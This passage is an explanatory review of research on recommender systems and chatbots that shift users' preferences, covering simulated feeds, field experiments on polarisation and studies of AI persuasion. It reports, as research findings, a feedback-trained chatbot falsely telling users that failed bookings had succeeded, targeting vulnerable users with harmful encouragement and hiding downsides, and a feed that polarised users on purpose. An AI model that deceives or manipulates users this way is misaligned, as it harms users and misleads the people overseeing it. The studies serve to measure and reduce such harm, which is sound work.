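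Part of the explanation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than the program's own learning does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another outer process that rewarded total results over several steps, the programs again cooperated, but they stopped when the period was only one step. But population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one step, so there had to be another cause.

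Krueger and colleagues suspected that the program misjudged its moves because of its habits, and tested this with *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½. But a program that usually repeats its last move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates can then rate cooperating as highly as defecting. In three of five runs, the Q-learning program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it had no outer selection process and ignored future rewards.

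This last result shows that a myopic method can go wrong, but not that it usually does. Across 30 runs, including those five, the program failed in ten. It failed only when Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The failures lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, so they weren't just a slow start.

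### A toy recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Seeing a topic at the top makes that type of user more interested in it. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender could therefore make its predictions more accurate by changing people's tastes or driving away those it predicted badly.

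The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict which article a user would click on. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 copies each, both with and without selecting copies for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and more accurate overall. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and it made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

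Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained with selection changed users less than the others when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. This fits the blog post's tentative suggestion that a weak system gains more from learning what people like than from altering it, but it also suggests that the balance could shift as systems improve. The 60% figure is specific to this toy world and can't be used to estimate where the crossover would occur in a real feed.

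Krueger and colleagues wrote rules that made users' tastes and loyalty respond to the feed, so the experiment tests whether selection amplifies such changes, not whether real people respond this way. The pattern also held only when all types of user were about equally common at first and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Because A/B tests resemble population-based training, a long test could favour the habit-forming clip in the two-clip example. But a real A/B test usually compares fewer versions and has noisier results, so it may select less strongly for influence.

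### Planning to change people's tastes

Selection can reward influence by accident, but a feed that plans ahead can pursue it directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares short-sighted feeds with ones that plan ahead, using simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and nearly all users started near 130°. Over ten steps, they drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy well. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle also chose less randomly, so a feed could get more engagement by steering users there.

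The long-horizon feed drove most users towards one spot on the circle. The myopic feed pushed them the same way, but much less. To judge whether users had benefited, Carroll and colleagues scored each feed's selections by users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed that chose at random. They also trained versions with a reward for scoring well on all three measures.

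| Scored by | Myopic feed | Long-horizon feed | Myopic, with all three scores | Long-horizon, with all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised ordinary engagement by 31%, from 5.71 to 7.49. But the long-horizon feed's selections scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original tastes. An engagement dashboard would show only the increase, so the company would conclude that users were happier.

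The experiment shows that this can happen, but Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They say that not all real settings would be like this, and that real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world. A random feed is only a stand-in for how people would develop without a recommender, since people don't choose what to read at random.

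*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the feed shows left- or right-wing users a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

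Suppose each opposing post raises the chance of a click on the user's own side by a tenth. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts would produce about 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts first would produce only 0.7 clicks on average, but it would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 left-wing posts would then produce 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

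The feed learned such a strategy through Q-learning. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying a user's political views, showed mainly opposing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to posts the user agreed with. It did the reverse for right-wing users and didn't use the strategy on centrists, because its posts couldn't polarise them. It used the same strategy on users who weren't in its training, so it hadn't simply memorised the original five.

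Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a feed exploits tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change people's preferences. The definition doesn't depend on the feed's intentions, but it is hard to apply outside a simulation because nobody can train a real feed on people whose preferences it can't change.

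They also found that a much cruder feed did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had performed best. They take this as evidence that the trained feed tampers even when a safer policy would do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude feed also polarised people as a side effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably reaches the best policy. Their experiment therefore shows that tampering is rewarded in this small world, but not how easily a large commercial system would discover it among billions of videos.

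### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models provide a harder test because they can generate any text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, booking a trip, advice on a risky action such as trying smoking, and politics. They point out that recommenders also commonly learn from repeated rounds of deployment or from simulated users.

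Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to pretend that failed bookings had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error and immediately gave a better rating. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. In the advice conversations, it left out the disadvantages of harmful actions, which made users much more likely to take them and then rate it well. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed the same kinds of behaviour.

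Only some of this counts as changing people. The therapy and politics conversations lasted a single turn, so the model could only exploit what users already wanted to hear. The advice conversations are closer to Russell's claim, because the model got better ratings by changing what the user did. But Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful action if they took it, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic for most people.

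They then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Harm like this is hard to detect by checking averages. If 2% of users lost ten points on a 100-point wellbeing scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.2 points.

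Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the trained models. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on those tests. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

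Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They expect better training methods to change this. For now, their result suggests that a system doesn't have to plan far ahead to learn manipulation, and it gives little reason to think existing methods are good at teaching manipulation over long conversations. Their experiments involved no real users, though they mention separate work in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters.

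### What deployed recommenders do

Companies other than YouTube have also tried reinforcement learning, which makes these experiments more relevant than they would be if all feeds were myopic. Facebook published a reinforcement learning platform called Horizon in 2018 and used it to help decide which notifications to send. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Horizon and a 2020 Facebook paper on how often to deliver messages as signs that large platforms have begun to adopt the method. Carroll and colleagues say that such work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere has significantly improved performance in practice.

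The name "reinforcement learning" doesn't reveal how far ahead a system looks. That depends largely on the discount factor γ, which sets how much a reward counts for each step of delay. A rough guide to the horizon is

number of steps that matter ≈ 1 / (1 − γ)

A feed trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0 is optimized only for the next response. With γ = 0.9, its horizon is about ten recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans used 0.999, which gives a horizon of about a thousand recommendations, but their sessions ended after 30. Facebook's notification system used a method that can plan ahead, but its engineers' account doesn't establish whether a myopic method would have done as well.

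Even a documented gain from planning wouldn't show that a feed had changed anyone's preferences. A feed might increase viewing over a month by introducing people to channels they would always have liked, by avoiding clickbait that annoys them the next day, or by making them more extreme. Total viewing alone wouldn't distinguish between these causes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. Russell may be right about what some feeds have learned, but in his passage he describes an incentive as if it were an observed result. Field experiments can show whether feeds change people, but not whether training rewarded a feed for doing so.

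### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make feeds myopic by giving them no credit for future viewing. Training then wouldn't reward a feed for changing users today so that they watch more tomorrow. The drawback is that training also wouldn't reward useful foresight, such as sparing people a clip that they will regret and that might make them leave.

Myopia is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The unit tests showed that an outer selection process can bring the long horizon back, so the company would have to change how it chooses between versions as well as how it trains each one. Consequence-invariant training is the strictest approach because it forbids any selection for the effects of a system's outputs. Even a myopic feed may change people. Krueger and colleagues stress that a system with no incentive to change preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to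 preserve them, and Carroll and colleagues' myopic feed shifted its users without gaining anything later. Myopia may even cause harm in chatbots trained on immediate approval, if users give a thumbs-up today to advice that hurts them next month.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* for training that selects between versions of a program. It rotates programs through different copies of the environment, so if a program improves future conditions in one copy, another program gets the benefit. This greatly reduced failures in both unit tests, and every Q-learning run passed. But with ten programs and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

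In the toy recommender, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the extra changes in users, and it hampered learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences had become so different that the best recommendations for one were wrong for another. A company could try something similar by reassigning users to a different version of its feed every day, but it would then have trouble learning which version kept subscribers for a year, which is often what it most wants to know.

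Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives*, which let a feed plan ahead but give it credit for only some of the ways it can raise its score. A recommendation can increase clicks directly, because the user likes it, or indirectly, by changing what the user likes later. The feed's designers try to count only the direct effect, for instance by estimating how many clicks a plan would get if the user's tastes stayed the same.

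In the political example, that would remove the reward for polarising the strong-left user. The plan with seven right-wing posts produces about 18 clicks, but with the user's tastes held constant it would score only 9.9 (0.7 for those posts and 23 × 0.4 = 9.2 for the rest). Thirty left-wing posts would score 12, so a feed trained on this measure would select them instead. A feed trained well on this measure would have no incentive to tamper with users' tastes, however far ahead it planned.

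It is hard to know what people's tastes are and how they would have changed without the feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A feed that relied on an old model of that person would keep showing them very little political news. If it updated the model from their clicks, it could again be rewarded for changing what they clicked on. They conclude that there is no quick fix, but suggest splitting a recommender into parts, with a myopic part representing the user and parts that plan ahead representing others, such as the people who make the content. That might only move the problem, because a part that plans for video makers would be rewarded if viewers learned to prefer those makers' videos.

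Designers can also let a feed influence people within limits. Carroll and colleagues' three-part score rewards a long-horizon feed for staying close to what users originally liked and what they would have come to like with random recommendations. The score doesn't require perfect knowledge of how people change. It still produced a much safer feed when Carroll and colleagues trained the feed on a model of users learned from past choices instead of on the simulated users themselves. But the method needs a good account of how people choose, and it penalises harmful changes and also harmless ones, such as a teenager coming to love opera through the feed.

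Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that there is an untouched set of preferences to return to. They argue that people form preferences by dealing with tools, institutions and one another, and that schools and public health campaigns shape them on purpose. They want designers to govern how preferences change by limiting manipulation and requiring that people would endorse the changes on reflection. This would allow the opera but not the polarisation. Somebody would also have to decide which changes people would endorse, and a company that profits from viewing is badly placed to judge. For language models, Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, recommends "bounded personalization", which adapts to each user within safety rules that apply to everyone. Those rules would have to cover the booking assistant's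 remark about the weather, even though it breaks no obvious prohibition.

Limiting influence may also reduce engagement. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, engagement with the long-horizon feed fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, when they trained it on all three scores, though they describe the loss as slight. That left it 8% below the ordinary myopic feed. The simulation can't predict how much a real company would lose, but Kuaishou considered a gain of about half a percent in viewing time worth reporting, so even a far smaller loss would be hard to justify to the people who run A/B tests.

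## How much recommendations change people

A recommender acts only through its users, so the harm it can do, such as weakening a government or starting a panic, depends on how much its recommendations change people. In simulations, feeds changed users' tastes a lot, but programmers had decided how the simulated users would respond. Since 2020, researchers have also changed the feeds of thousands of real volunteers and compared them with people whose feeds stayed the same. Most of these experiments are about politics, because many people fear that feeds make voters more extreme and more hostile to one another.

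Many of the results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

### Switching the algorithm off

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which some users had a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

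Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that feeds trap people among those who agree with them. For three months, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down some users' feeds. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the comparison group. The study included 23,377 people and measured eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

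*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists several explanations the researchers offered. Three months may be too short, and people are hard to persuade during a bitter election. Politics is also a small part of Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues found that explicitly political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, so even a large change to the feed made only a small difference to that person's political information.

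Meta could not block publication, but it helped to design the studies. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the project, called the work rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Part of the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

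### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After a first video, viewers chose the next from a list of four. Some viewers got a balanced list, with two videos on each side of the issue, while others got a slanted list, with three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. Each person watched up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average.

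With the slanted list, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with a balanced list, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random from the slanted list would have shifted choices by about 12 points, so viewers' choices largely reflected the mix of videos they were offered.

In four experiments with a total of 8,883 people, participants' opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant changes were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. The fourth tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing some people increasingly extreme videos and also found no substantial effect.

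Moderates' opinions did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, so the method could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues conclude that feeds are probably not radicalising large numbers of people, but they say that 23 minutes can't reveal the effects of years of viewing, or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

A longer study, *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024), followed 2,142 frequent users on YouTube itself for a month. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from balanced news channels in the background on some users' computers, so YouTube began to recommend more news. These people watched more news, and the effect outlasted the two weeks. Their viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives. But the extension had no effect on how accurate their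 beliefs were, how much they disliked the other party or how strongly they supported democratic norms.

### Hostile posts and X's algorithm

Two experiments on X did change attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For seven days in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. The 1,256 participants then rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

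People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term growth in party hostility in the United States. These estimates are rough, and the first could be as low as 0.15 degrees or as high as 4.06. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

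*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm X used in 2023, without the company's involvement. The study randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the experiment tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

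Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Turning it off had no significant effect on these opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

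Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for this asymmetry. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people started following those activists. They would still see their posts if they later returned to the chronological feed. People who had been switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. Another possible reason is that people who choose a chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, respond differently to the algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for personality.

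*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, Kamin and Rutherford, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms designed to reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. A browser extension applied them to people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Independent trials depend on volunteers like these, who may not be typical users.

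| Study | People | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | Fewer like-minded posts | None of 0.12 standard deviations or more |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | 23 minutes on average | More one-sided videos | Almost none |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,142 | 1 month | More news | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder, out of 100 |
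| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | 0.12 standard deviations when turned on, none when turned off |

### Why the results differ

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the effect Gauthier and colleagues found on X is about the same size as the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. A slightly weaker effect on Facebook could have gone undetected.

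The experiments also changed people's feeds in different ways. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, while Piccardi and colleagues picked out the posts most likely to cause hostility. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil posts.

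Most of the trials took something away from people who had used an algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm had already influenced their opinions and the accounts they followed, a few months without it might not reverse this. Leaving a platform entirely is a bigger change, because it also removes the accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In a similar 2020 experiment, people who deactivated it reported fewer net votes for Donald Trump, although the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

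An experiment on individuals also leaves the rest of society unchanged. A volunteer who switches to a chronological feed still has friends, journalists and politicians who use the algorithm. Suppose, to invent some figures, that feeds have made politicians ruder, which makes everyone feel 10 degrees colder towards the other party, and that each person's own feed adds another 2 degrees. An experiment that changes some people's feeds would find only the 2 degrees, because both groups hear the same politicians. The total effect could also be smaller than the experiment suggests, for instance if people who see hostile posts provoke others into defending the other side. Only experiments on whole communities could measure it.

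Feeds are optimised for engagement, so polarisation may also not be their strongest effect. The algorithms clearly increased engagement, since people used Facebook and Instagram much less without them. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Promoting hostile political posts over moderate ones may therefore do little to increase engagement. If polarisation is only a side effect, we can't infer from its small size what a feed could do if someone trained it to change opinions.

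### Watching, believing and wanting

Recommendations influence what people watch much more than what they believe. This makes sense, because watching a suggested clip takes one tap, while changing one's mind about gun control may mean disagreeing with friends and family. The effect on what people want is harder to measure.

*Recommended Selves* uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another clip, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wishing not to want another clip. Someone who keeps scrolling after deciding to stop satisfies the first kind and frustrates the second. The paper argues that feeds often satisfy first-order desires at the expense of second-order ones because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people would want on reflection.

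The field experiments fit this account but don't confirm it. People who switched to X's algorithm were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down on X than people who stayed on the chronological feed. In the Meta study, people with a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, and Iyer reports that they spent more on TikTok and YouTube. But people would also spend more time on a feed that had improved. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction in either direction, which would be surprising if the algorithm had trapped many people in a habit they hated.

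Yu and colleagues also showed some YouTube users a banner about the benefits of following the news. The banner had no observable effect on what they watched, whereas changing their recommendations did. Reminding people of good intentions may therefore be much less effective than changing their recommendations, though some of these users may simply not have wanted to watch more news.

Researchers could better test for compulsive use by asking people in advance how long they want to spend on a feed, letting them set a limit, and recording how often they override it and whether they regret doing so. A feed that kept people on it for hours against their own wishes would harm them even if it never changed a political opinion, and experiments on polarisation would not measure that harm. Hoang's worry that feeds distract people from serious problems also depends more on time and attention than on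 belief.

### Persuasion by conversational AI

Unlike an ordinary feed, a language model can write its own arguments and reply to objections, so it gives a better idea of what a much more capable recommender might do.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. Each person talked with one model, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average effect was 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

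| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.50 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The reply-picking program was another kind of post-training and worked much like a feed's ranker. It predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be and sent the one with the highest score. With this program, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

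The small effect of personalisation is surprising, because a recommender's main advantage is its information about the user. But the models had only a few facts about each person, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion. A feed may have years of records of what someone watches and skips, and the study doesn't show that such records would be useless for persuasion.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best methods would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

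*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They later had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place.

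| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

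AI also affected what people did with their money. Participants in another experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

These effects look much larger than those in the feed experiments, but the two kinds of experiment made different comparisons. In the AI experiments, one group heard the AI argue for one side and the comparison group heard no argument. In the YouTube experiment, both groups saw videos from both sides, in different proportions. The people in the AI experiments were also taking part in a paid study, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can leave as soon as a video feels like a lecture.

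### Whether persuasion levels off

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

Nobody knows whether the effect would level off or keep growing if the conversations continued. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the total carried over to the next month, the total just after each conversation would level off at about 17 points (10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7). If each conversation instead left a permanent change of 1.9 points, twenty conversations would add 38 points. The first assumption resembles the one-month results from 2025, when 36–42% of the effect remained, and the second resembles the later follow-up.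 Neither study tested repeated persuasion on the same issue, so the data don't favour either assumption.

There are some reasons to expect a limit to persuasion. If it keeps rising by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, adding 10 points this way would take about two million times as much computation. Even this trend is uncertain, because among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 20 claims to 40 would add only about as much as going from 10 to 20. People's reading speed also limits how many claims they can take in.

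However, the experiments with debaters show that AI can be more persuasive than the most persuasive humans, at least in text conversations. This answers an objection raised in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), that language models might have little impact because they couldn't improve on the best human messages. The paper also suggests that a model trained directly on successful persuasion might discover methods that people don't understand, much as programs have found new ways to play Go. So far the AI's advantage has come from making a great many claims very quickly. The experiments don't rule out stranger methods, but they provide no evidence of them.

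### Slight effects on many people, strong effects on a few

Small effects on many people can have large consequences when a decision is close. If two candidates are level, moving 1% of voters from one to the other creates a two-point lead. Most of the feed experiments would probably miss an effect that small. But X's algorithm changed people's opinions on issues without changing which party they supported, so changing people's opinions may not change their votes. Jones and Bergen note that if both sides use equally persuasive AI, their efforts may cancel out. That would be less likely if the owner of the feed or the AI took a side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

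Even if recommendations decided an election, that would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe would require the damage to build up over time, as the accumulative view supposes, or a government that never gave up power.

An average could hide a strong effect on a small group, as in the chatbot experiment with a few susceptible users. Suppose a feed changes one user in a thousand by two standard deviations, enough to turn an average person into an extremist, and has no effect on anyone else. The average would move by 0.002 standard deviations, a sixtieth of the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. One in a thousand of Meta's daily users would be about 3.6 million people. This example is hypothetical, and a null result is not evidence that such an effect exists.

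A recommendation system could also cause a catastrophe by influencing a few people with unusual power, such as those who control weapons, run dangerous laboratories or can shut down an AI system. In a survey about policy, nearly half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for human persuaders. But an official deciding whether to launch a missile has advisers and procedures, and far more at stake than someone answering a survey. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

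Important decisions often need several people to agree. If a system had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of five officials, it would persuade all five only once in 100,000 attempts. The chances might not be independent, because an official who is convinced may convince the others. The system would also have to reach the officials and keep their attention. A feed can show them clips, but it can't identify which clip a minister watched before making a decision unless someone gives it that information. An AI assistant that an official consults all day would have far more opportunity to persuade them, and a nine-minute conversation with a stranger is a poor guide to how much influence it could gain.

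The data don't justify extrapolating from small effects to large ones. If the 2.11 degrees of warmth from one week repeated every week for a year, the total would be about 110 degrees on a scale that stops at 100. A 21-pence increase in donations from a £1 bonus also doesn't show that AI could persuade people to give up their savings. Results about existing feeds don't guarantee safety either, because nobody designed those feeds to change political opinions.

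The reassuring results may also not apply to young people. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 on average, so most had formed their political views before algorithmic feeds existed. Teenagers who have always got their news from a feed may be easier to influence, and a seven-week trial of middle-aged adults can't measure how different those teenagers' views would have been without the feed.
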